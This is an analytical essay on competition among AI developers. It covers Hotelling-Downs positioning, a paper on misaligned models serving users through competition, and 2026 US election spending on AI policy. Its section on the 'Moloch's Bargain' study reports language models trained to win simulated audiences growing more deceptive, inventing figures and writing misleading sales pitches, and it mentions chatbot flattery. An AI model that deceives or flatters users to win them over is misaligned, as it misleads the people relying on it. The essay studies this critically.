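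Outsiders' low valuations also give investors a reason to back them that voters don't have. For $100 million, an investor can buy 10 per cent of a start-up valued at $1 billion. If the start-up has a 5 per cent chance of being worth $100 billion and is otherwise worthless, that stake is worth $500 million on average, ignoring later share sales. The same investment in a company valued at $900 billion would be worth $133 million on average if that company had a 60 per cent chance of reaching $2 trillion and was otherwise worthless. Investors have kept funding new laboratories such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, and many of them back several competitors. Adept, which gave up because it would have had to raise too much money, fits the analogy better.

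Two or three developers sell most frontier AI, but training costs alone could explain that, without Duverger's law. Telling the two explanations apart requires looking at why small developers fail. In a Duverger-like market, customers leave a small developer because they expect everyone else to leave. If costs are the problem, a developer can keep its customers and still run out of money, as Character.AI did.

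The analogy would be stronger if the first developer to build much more powerful AI took nearly the whole market. Finishing second would then be worth as little as it is in a district election, and investors would have more reason to abandon any developer that seemed unlikely to finish first.

### The Hotelling-Downs model

A second explanation for Duverger's law depends on candidates instead of voters. *How Good Is a Two-Party Election Game?* (2020) describes models in which two established candidates choose policies that leave no room for a third. These models build on the work of the economists Harold Hotelling, who studied where firms locate, and Anthony Downs, who applied his idea to political parties.

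*Equilibrium Computation in the Hotelling-Downs Model of Spatial Competition* (Bhaskar and Pyne, 2024) describes the basic model. Voters are spread along a line, each votes for the nearest candidate, and each candidate picks the position that wins the most votes. For AI, the line can measure how cautious people want a chatbot to be, from 0, where it answers almost anything, to 1, where it refuses anything that carries the slightest risk. We assume for now that users are spread evenly along this line and that all chatbots are equally good and cost the same.

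If firm A is at 0.3 and firm B at 0.7, the users divide at the halfway point, 0.5, and each firm gets half. If A moves to 0.6, the dividing point moves to 0.65 and A gets 65 per cent. B can then win most of the users by moving to just below 0.6. At least one firm can gain users by moving until both are at 0.5. If users are unevenly spread, the firms meet at the median user, who has half the users on each side.

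Three firms usually can't settle into stable positions. If all three are in the middle, one of them can move slightly to one side and take nearly half the users. Once they spread out, the outer two gain by moving inward, until the one between them has so few users that it jumps to the outside. *On the Geographic Incentives of Multiple Concurrent Proposers* (2026) notes that four or more firms can settle in some cases, and that they then spread out. For example, four firms can settle with two at 1/4 and two at 3/4.

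### Leaving no room for a newcomer

When two firms are in the middle, a newcomer can position itself just to one side of them and take almost half the users, leaving the first two with about a quarter each.

Suppose instead that they expect a newcomer and place themselves at *a* and 1 − *a*, with *a* below 1/2. Just outside either firm, the newcomer would get almost *a*. Anywhere between them, it would get half of the gap, (1 − 2*a*)/2. The established firms want the larger of these two shares to be as small as possible. Since one rises with *a* and the other falls, the best choice is where they are equal:

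*a* = (1 − 2*a*)/2, so *a* = 1/4

With firms at 1/4 and 3/4, a newcomer gets at most a quarter of the users. If it chooses the midpoint, the established firms keep 37.5 per cent each.

The established firms may not have to share the market with a newcomer. If a newcomer needs 30 per cent of the users to cover its training costs, it stays out, and the established firms keep half each. They could even move a little closer together, to 0.3 and 0.7, without attracting it. Higher entry costs thus allow established firms to resemble each other more. A newcomer that needs only 20 per cent would enter wherever they stood.

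The argument assumes that firms keep their positions. A shop can't easily move across town, but a developer can make its chatbot more or less cautious within weeks, so a newcomer can't predict much about the developer's position next year from its position today. A developer's reputation changes more slowly and may be better at deterring newcomers.

### Prices, quality and users who walk away

The middle becomes much less attractive once firms set prices, because two firms in the same spot sell the same product, which leads to a price war. The economist Claude d'Aspremont and his co-authors showed that firms competing on price therefore tend to move apart (recounted in Cohen and Peleg, 2019, *Hotelling Games with Random Tolerance Intervals*).

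Suppose that using a chatbot at a distance *d* from one's ideal is as bad as paying *t* × *d*² more. If everyone buys from one of two firms placed symmetrically around the middle, each firm's markup over marginal cost is *t* times the distance between them. With *t* at $20 a month, the markup is zero when both firms are in the middle, $10 when they are at 1/4 and 3/4, and $20 when they are at opposite ends. In this version of the model, firms that choose their positions before their prices go to opposite ends, which *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) calls maximum differentiation. But at equal prices, a newcomer in the empty middle would get half the users, so the threat of entry pulls the firms back towards each other.

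Differences in quality keep firms changing position. Suppose firm A's model is enough better than firm B's that users would choose it even if it were up to 0.1 further from their ideal. If both firms are at 0.5, A gets every user. B can win nearly 40 per cent of them by moving to just below 0.4, but A can then move to the same position and take everyone again. The better firm gains by copying its rival, while the weaker firm gains by being different. The lead among frontier developers changes so often that each will at times have a reason to copy its rivals and at times a reason to differ from them.

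Cohen and Peleg examine users who choose nothing if every option is too far from their ideal. In a simple case, nobody accepts a chatbot more than 0.25 away. Two firms in the middle then reach only the users between 0.25 and 0.75 and get a quarter of the total each, while firms at 0.25 and 0.75 reach everyone and get half each. When the limit varies at random from user to user, Cohen and Peleg find that three or more firms, if they settle at all, settle at equal distances from their neighbours. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) describes another reason for producers to differ, which is that in its model they lose when their output resembles a rival's.

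### Whether developers' safety positions converge

The line from 0 to 1 measures how readily a chatbot refuses a request, which users notice every day. Developers also decide how long to test a model before training a stronger one, but few customers choose a chatbot on that basis. The Hotelling-Downs model therefore explains little about such precautions, and the models of racing fit them better.

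OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, which looks like convergence. In the dispute over military uses, Anthropic kept limits that OpenAI seemed willing to relax, which looks more like firms spreading out to serve different customers. But regulators and employees also influenced these decisions, and the model includes neither group.

Convergence on the median user would not necessarily make AI safer, because that user may want fewer precautions than the public needs. It would not be ideal for users either. If users are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, the nearest chatbot is on average 0.25 away from the one a user wants when both firms are in the middle, compared with 0.125 when the firms are at 1/4 and 3/4.

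### When misaligned models compete

A variety of models can help users even if no developer offers what they want, according to *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines when several misaligned models can together serve a user as well as one perfectly aligned model. A model is misaligned when its goals, or those its developer gave it, differ from the user's.

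Suppose two drug companies each sponsor a medical chatbot. Drug X would benefit a patient by 0.6 and drug Y by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first company's chatbot assigns X a value of 0.8 and Y a value of 0.3, while the second company's assigns X 0.4 and Y 0.7. Neither chatbot's values match the doctor's interests, but their averages equal the drugs' benefits, 0.6 for X and 0.5 for Y, because the biases cancel out.

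The set of all weighted averages of the providers' interests is their convex hull. Collina and colleagues require the user's interests to lie in or near it. Write *u*(*a*, *y*) for the value to the user of taking action *a* when the true state of the world is *y*, and *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) for its value to provider *i*. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and state

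|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

The error, ε, is zero if some weighted average matches the user's interests apart from a constant. Each provider commits to a way of answering questions. The user learns what all of them have chosen, then consults them and acts.

One example shows why the providers must respond to each other. A judge has to decide a case in which the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer both know the truth.

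| Verdict | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicts the guilty | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Convicts the innocent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acquits the guilty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acquits the innocent | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The judge's payoff is always the sum of the two lawyers' payoffs, which satisfies the condition apart from a change of scale. Suppose first that each lawyer ignores the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge who knows only the odds will convict. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, and half of the guilty ones too. When the defence lawyer says "innocent", the defendant is therefore equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge is assumed to acquit. The judge's average payoff is 5/3, compared with 2 if the judge knew the truth.

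This can't last once the lawyers take each other into account, because the prosecutor now gets 2/3 on average and would get 4/3 by revealing the truth. Whenever the judge gets less than 2, the truth would raise the sum of the lawyers' payoffs, so at least one of them would gain by telling it. The judge therefore gets 2 in equilibrium.

The main theorem generalises this argument. If a perfectly aligned provider could teach the user which action is best, then in every equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse with the misaligned providers than with the aligned one. With an ε of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the user loses at most 0.1. The same bound holds without the teaching assumption if the user tests all the providers first, then consults only the best. A third version covers users who sometimes choose an inferior action, but its bound allows some further error.

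### How often the condition holds

Biases could cancel because companies have opposed interests, as in the drug example, or because each developer tries to serve the user but errs in a random direction. Collina and colleagues calculate how many providers are enough for random errors to average out. With ten possible actions, ten possible states and an ε of 0.1, their formula gives 415 providers for a 95 per cent chance of success. Fewer may be enough in practice, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and they use similar methods and data, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

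The researchers also tested averaging on data. They had GPT-4.1 mini judge 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would, then created 100 "providers" by rewording its instructions. The best weighted average had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single provider. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was about 71 per cent, although an unweighted average did worse than the best single provider. Weighted averages of nine language models' answers to opinion polls also matched individual Americans better than any single model.

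These results show that a good mixture often exists, but the researchers found its weights by fitting them to the user's known answers. The fit also measures average error, whereas the theorem depends on the largest error. A separate simulation tested competition among up to six providers. The user never did worse than the theorem's bound, and adding a second provider usually helped considerably.

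The condition fails when all providers share a bias. Suppose each one values long conversations 0.3 more than the user does because they bring in money. Every weighted average then contains the same 0.3 bias, however many such providers there are. The constant *c* shifts the value of short and long conversations equally, so it can at best reduce the maximum error, ε, from 0.3 to 0.15. This still allows a loss of up to 0.3, the whole of the bias.

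Even when the condition holds, the theorem protects only the user, so competition would also better serve someone who wants help with a cyberattack. Collina and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the user draws the right conclusions from the models' outputs and that the providers find an equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the approach to many users with different interests. One of its conditions is that each provider's interests are close to a weighted sum of the users' interests, so a bias that no user shares would again be a problem.

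### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found that competition for an audience can make models less honest. They trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to sell electronics, campaign for election and post news on social media. For each task they used 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to stay faithful to this material.

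In El and Zou's experiments, a model wrote two competing messages about the same product, candidate or article. GPT-4o mini then played 20 audience members, many of them film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and chose between the messages. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning message. The other, which they call text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience members thought of both messages. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked the messages for deception.

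The table gives the results for text feedback. In sales, deception means misleading marketing. In the other two tasks, it means figures that don't appear in the source.

| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
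| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six rows. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where about 49 of 1,024 contained invented figures, up from about 17. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 rather than at least 78. El and Zou also found that the share of Qwen's campaign speeches containing populist language rose from 27 to 30 per cent. Encouragement of dangerous behaviour became slightly more common but stayed below 2 per cent.

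Some of the increases are less impressive than the abstract suggests. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 per cent rise amounts to about three extra pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of the runs it flagged 2.54 per cent of the pitches both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the third.

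The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the characters with short profiles listing age, sex, education, home area and income, misleading sales pitches and populist language still increased. Invented figures in campaign speeches did not increase on average, and encouragement of dangerous behaviour fell slightly.

A test with human participants supports the gains in persuasion. They compared sales pitches from Llama before and after training, and chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent. But they only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. They did not buy the products or find out that a watch case described as silicone was made of another material.

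Simulated audiences can't show what happens after people discover that a claim is false. Real customers return products and write bad reviews, candidates attack each other's false claims, and regulators fine companies. El and Zou accept that real users might punish invented facts, which would reduce the problem. They also ran into a safeguard when OpenAI's system blocked them from training GPT-4o mini on their election material, though it allowed the sales and social media tasks.

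### Why the two results differ

The audiences in the two studies know very different things. In the theory of Collina and colleagues, the user knows how each provider answers in every situation and can work out how far to trust it. A provider gains nothing by inventing facts, because the user can tell they are invented. El and Zou's audience members saw only two short messages and picked the one they liked, so a model was not penalized for inventing a detail that sounded good.

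The competitors' interests also differ between a trial and El and Zou's study. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer want opposite verdicts, so each gains by exposing what the other hides. In the study, models wrote rival messages about the same product, and both could gain from exaggerating its merits. No weighted average removes this shared bias. The models also could not answer each other.

An experiment could separate these causes. If El and Zou's audience could read the original product description before choosing, any fall in deception would show how much the audience's ignorance had contributed to it. Letting one model point out the other's false claims would test the effect of opposed interests.

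Customers of frontier developers can judge some qualities of a model more easily than others. A programmer finds out within minutes whether a model's code runs, so competition should reward models that write working code. Flattery is harder to notice, and users may prefer it. Customers can rarely check whether a developer tested its model properly for dangerous abilities, and every developer gains by sounding careful.

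## Campaign money and AI policy in the 2026 US elections

A central dispute between two networks of super PACs in the November 2026 elections was whether Congress or the states should write laws requiring AI developers to let outsiders check their models. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include OpenAI's president, wanted light national rules that would override state laws. Public First, which has ties to Anthropic, wanted stricter safeguards and opposed freezing state laws unless strong national ones replaced them.

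### Federal preemption and state laws

Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety, so states such as California and New York have written their own. A national law could override these state laws (federal preemption), and how much it overrode would depend on whether it set a ceiling or a floor. Suppose a state gives developers three days to report a dangerous incident, and Congress then sets a limit of 15. If the national law is a ceiling, developers have 15 days everywhere. The state's three-day limit survives if the national law is a floor, and the 15-day limit then applies only where states have weaker rules or none.

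Technology companies want one set of rules for the whole country. Matt Schruers, who heads their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued on a panel in December that conflicting state rules burden companies, especially small ones (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some states, for example, require online services to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do it. CCIA estimates that preempting state rules would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions and that $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

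Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied on the same panel that states act because Congress hasn't, and that Congress can learn from their experiments. He also conceded that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That position is in some tension with his own bill, which would have made frontier developers publish safety plans in Utah.

After the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025, the Trump administration tried to override them without Congress. The president's December 2025 order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties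 group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Pressure from Washington led two states to weaken or abandon AI legislation without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one after xAI and the Justice Department sued. In Utah, Fiefia's bill cleared a state House committee without dissent but died after the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

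Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. State laws on frontier AI deal mainly with these matters, so the bill would leave states little to add.

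### The method borrowed from Fairshake

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's spending tracker. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake built up a very large fund, supported friendly candidates in both parties and spent heavily against candidates who wanted stricter rules. Other politicians could see the risk of opposing the industry. When Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million, it said it would help allies in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding AI back, Fortune (2025) reported.

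This kind of threat costs a super PAC little as long as few politicians defy it. Suppose a super PAC has $32 million, enough for four serious attacks at $8 million each. If only four legislators sponsor safety bills, each can expect an attack, but if 40 do, each faces a 10 per cent chance of one. Legislators who want AI rules have a coordination problem much like the developers', because each is safer if the others speak out too.

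The threat also has to be believable, so the attacks must seem to work. Fairshake's best-known target in 2024 was Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost his seat. In 2026 Brown won an Ohio Senate race even though crypto money again supported the other side, according to McHugh, Sutton and colleagues in *Big Tech goes down with GOP*.

### Who gave the money

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $25 million each, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. Leading the Future passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A later offshoot, Building the Future, supports candidates who favour data centres.

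The network has raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's count of its filings. Leading the Future claimed more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Bloomberg describes the $140 million as committed, and some of it may never have arrived. Brockman, for example, later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, that doesn't have to name its donors or publish what it raises.

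Public First has a similar structure. A nonprofit, Public First Action, funds one super PAC for each party and a nonpartisan one. Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Most of its donors are unknown. Transformer argues in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that passing money through a nonprofit defeats the usual requirement that super PACs disclose their donors. The criticism is fair, and awkward for a group that demands transparency from AI companies.

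Some of the money came from companies and some from their executives. The Brockmans' $25 million was their own money, not OpenAI's. On the other side, Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million, while his company, Anthropic, gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says neither of its gifts may be used to influence the election of any candidate. Many news reports had assumed the first gift would pay for campaign advertising. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after journalists asked whether it was complying with a ban on political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

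Anthropic's money could still have helped candidates indirectly. Under US tax rules, a nonprofit like Public First Action can't make electioneering its main activity, and lawyers usually take this to mean that electioneering must be less than half of its spending. If the group spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections and stay within that limit. Without Anthropic, those donors would have had to pay for the education as well.

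Meta reportedly gave money directly to super PACs that work on state elections. Junto Intel, an anonymous website and a weak source, puts the total at $65 million, split between Forge the Future, which backs Republicans in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow, which backs Democrats in Illinois. The stated aim was to elect state legislators who oppose AI regulation. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, started in June 2026 to counter the industry's committees. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, it spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and a similar sum against Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana, both of whom lost.

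### The Alex Bores primary

Leading the Future chose to make an example of one opponent, Alex Bores. As a New York state legislator, he had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, which is so Democratic that the winner of the party's June primary could expect to win the seat.

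Think Big spent about $8.2 million against him, more than a fifth of the network's spending on congressional races. Public First spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, supporting him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

Leading the Future set out to defeat an author of a state AI law, and he lost. It's not clear that the group's money caused this, since Public First spent more to support him. Lasher, who won the seat, could have won without any outside spending. A critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that Leading the Future hadn't celebrated the result and took this as a sign that the group knew it wasn't responsible. It could also have kept quiet because the attack had become unpopular. Either way,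 the industry gained little in policy, because Lasher also supports AI safety.

The attack also hurt Leading the Future. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time of the vote, and its organisers attributed this to anger at the industry's spending. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew his second gift. The investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

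It is harder to tell whether the attack frightened other politicians, because a legislator who quietly drops a bill leaves no record of the reason. It didn't deter Fiefia, who criticised AI super PACs in his campaign for the Utah Senate and beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals for the two networks differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they count different things. The narrowest count includes only independent expenditures, which are payments for advertisements and similar work supporting or opposing a named candidate without the candidate's involvement. Super PACs and other outside spenders must report these to the Federal Election Commission.

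| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by the super PACs, from filings | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Independent expenditures, from filings | $37.3 million | $23.3 million |
| Total spending in Bloomberg's account | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of those, elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

The figures for Leading the Future are fairly consistent. It spent $27.4 million on primaries, according to UA.News, and about $10 million on general elections, according to Stan, which together roughly match the $37.3 million in the filings. The larger total of $54 million could include staff, transfers to other groups and spending on state elections, such as the more than $2 million it spent on Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida. It raised $80.8 million, so spending $54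 million would leave $26.8 million, not far from the roughly $20 million that Stan says it had left.

Public First's figures are harder to check because the $63 million is the group's own number, and filings account for only $23.3 million of it. The rest may include advertisements that praise a politician without telling people how to vote, which the nonprofit does not have to report as election spending. The nonprofit also gave $3 million to a separate committee supporting Scott Wiener, a California state senator. Citation Needed lists more spending than income for Public First's super PACs, probably because committees report advertising near an election much sooner than they report donors.

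Sledge counts $50.7 million in primary spending by both networks. Subtracting Leading the Future's $27.4 million leaves $23.3 million, the same as Public First's total in the filings. If the two counts cover the same period, nearly all of Public First's reported spending was on primaries, and more than half of it was on Bores.

According to Stan, AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 congressional races. The two networks' independent expenditures make up about $61 million of this. Both networks spent far less than Elon Musk, who spent at least $445 million on the elections, and Fairshake, which spent $166 million.

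### What the win rates leave out

Bloomberg's count, which NDTV Profit carried in the days after the vote, shows that 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won. Two races are undecided, including one for a Senate seat in Mississippi, so the group's final success rate will be between 85 and 90 per cent. Public First's is 59 per cent. These figures don't show which group had more influence.

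Suppose one group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 per cent chance of winning with or without its money. About 39 of them win, but the group hasn't changed the results. Another group backs five outsiders and raises each one's chance of winning from 20 to 40 per cent. On average only two of them win, a success rate of 40 per cent, but that is one more than would have won without the group's support.

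In the general election, Leading the Future behaved more like the first group and put most of its money into safe seats. By late October, only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge. Leading the Future had money for more, with $31 million still available in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). When it did take risks, it mostly lost. Its committees spent about $5 million (estimates range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, with the highest based on the latest filings) on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote. Flint and another Republican, Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina, also lost after the network spent more than $500,000 on each.

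The November win rate also leaves out the primaries, which usually decide who goes to Congress from safe seats. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober before a Republican primary in Texas in March, and he won the nomination, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Any effect the advertisement had came in that primary.

Gober's advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and never mentioned AI. Its only reference to technology was his support for investment in Texas to "defeat China". Winning with such an advertisement may make a congressman grateful to the donors, but it doesn't show that voters share their view of regulation.

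Many of the results also had little to do with AI money. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Leading the Future spent half of its independent expenditures supporting Republicans, so it was likely to lose close races whatever voters thought of AI. The swing toward Democrats also helped the Democrats Public First supported, including Manny Rutinel, who won a closely divided district in Colorado. A fair test of the money's effect would compare Republicans who received AI money with similar Republicans who didn't.

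Even a winning candidate may not do what the donors want. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation after Leading the Future had spent more than $2 million supporting him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million in support, called for federal "guardrails" and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". Public First helped elect fewer people, but Rutinel and Wiener had each written a major state AI law, and two members who know the subject and want to legislate on it could have more influence than a dozen who only accepted help.

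### Research on campaign spending

Candidates who spend more usually win more often, but this is weak evidence that money wins elections, because donors prefer likely winners. The economist Steven Levitt tried to remove this bias in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes in the U.S. House* (1994). He compared repeat races between the same two candidates, whose qualities stayed roughly the same while their spending changed. He found that an extra $100,000 of spending, in 1990 dollars, raised a candidate's vote share by less than a third of a percentage point.

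In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments. Their best estimate was that campaign contact has, on average, no effect on whom people vote for in a general election. They did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow a party label. Most of the experiments tested visits, calls and mail, so the results are weaker evidence about television, but they support Leading the Future's decision to concentrate on primaries.

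Money can also buy influence without changing who wins. In an earlier experiment, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some offices that the attendees would be donors and others only that they would be local constituents. Members of Congress and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend when they knew they would meet donors. A group that wants access therefore has reason to support safe incumbents, who will still be in office next year. But getting a meeting does not guarantee a vote, and the donors in the experiment had given ordinary sums, not millions.

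### How much AI mattered to voters

In the NBC exit poll on 3 November, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and 76 per cent opposed a new data centre in their own community, according to IBTimes UK's *Silicon Valley's Trump Gamble Explodes in Its Face*. Two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. In February, Anthropic had cited a poll in which 69 per cent of Americans thought the government was "not doing enough to regulate the use of AI".

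The 56 per cent probably overstates how many votes AI changed. Someone can call several subjects major factors and still vote for their usual party. The question also combined AI with data centres, so the figure includes both people worried about electricity bills and people worried about losing control of advanced systems. Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican consultant, thought the Iran war and its effects at home mattered most to voters, although the party's ties to technology companies didn't help. In July, Axios had found no candidates who were clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

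Local ballot measures are better evidence of voters' views on data centres, because people vote on them separately from candidates. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 such measures, by Stan's count. Other counts of places that voted for restrictions range from 38 to 43. But a vote against a local data centre doesn't show what the voter thinks about safety tests for frontier models.

### Whether the issue is dividing by party

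Democratic candidates attacked technology companies in 2026. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for Congress or governor with Democratic advertisements about holding the industry to account, compared with two advertisements on Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. The group campaigns against the industry and wants Democrats to keep attacking it, so it has an interest in a high count, but the change is too large to be explained by how the group counted. One advertisement attacked Buckhout for having the support of an AI super PAC.

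Republicans are more divided. President Trump and the party's congressional leaders sided with the industry, but Fiefia won after defying the White House, and Donalds eventually supported state rules. Public First also backed Republicans such as Celeste Maloy of Utah. After the election, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members.

Voters may be less divided than the candidates. Measures against data centres passed almost everywhere, which is very unlikely to have happened on Democratic votes alone unless nearly all of those places lean heavily Democratic. If most voters in both parties want stricter rules, the Hotelling-Downs model predicts that Republican candidates will move towards that position too. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler quote Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, as saying after the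 vote that the party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to".

### Preemption since the vote

Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026, and the members elected in November take office only in January. The main change is to the FRONTIER Act, for which Trahan published a new outline on 19 November. The new version would make the national rules a minimum for states instead of a maximum, so states could keep more protective rules. It would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build better AI. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues.

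A floor can be hard to apply because someone has to decide whether the state or federal law is stricter. A state law might require faster incident reports than the federal law but omit its audits. Courts could compare the laws rule by rule or as a whole, and the two methods might give opposite answers. A floor also removes much of the benefit of preemption for the technology companies, since they would still face different rules in different states.

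The new majority can't pass such a bill alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, stressed the need for 60 votes after the election. Blocking a strict national law takes far fewer allies than passing one, so the network's allies in safe seats are more useful than one would expect from the races it lost.

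But Leading the Future wants a national standard, and blocking bills doesn't create one. As long as Congress does nothing, state laws remain in force unless a court strikes them down, and states can add more. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments in November. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah in the coming session. The original FRONTIER Act would block most of it, while Trahan's version would preserve any parts stricter than the national law.
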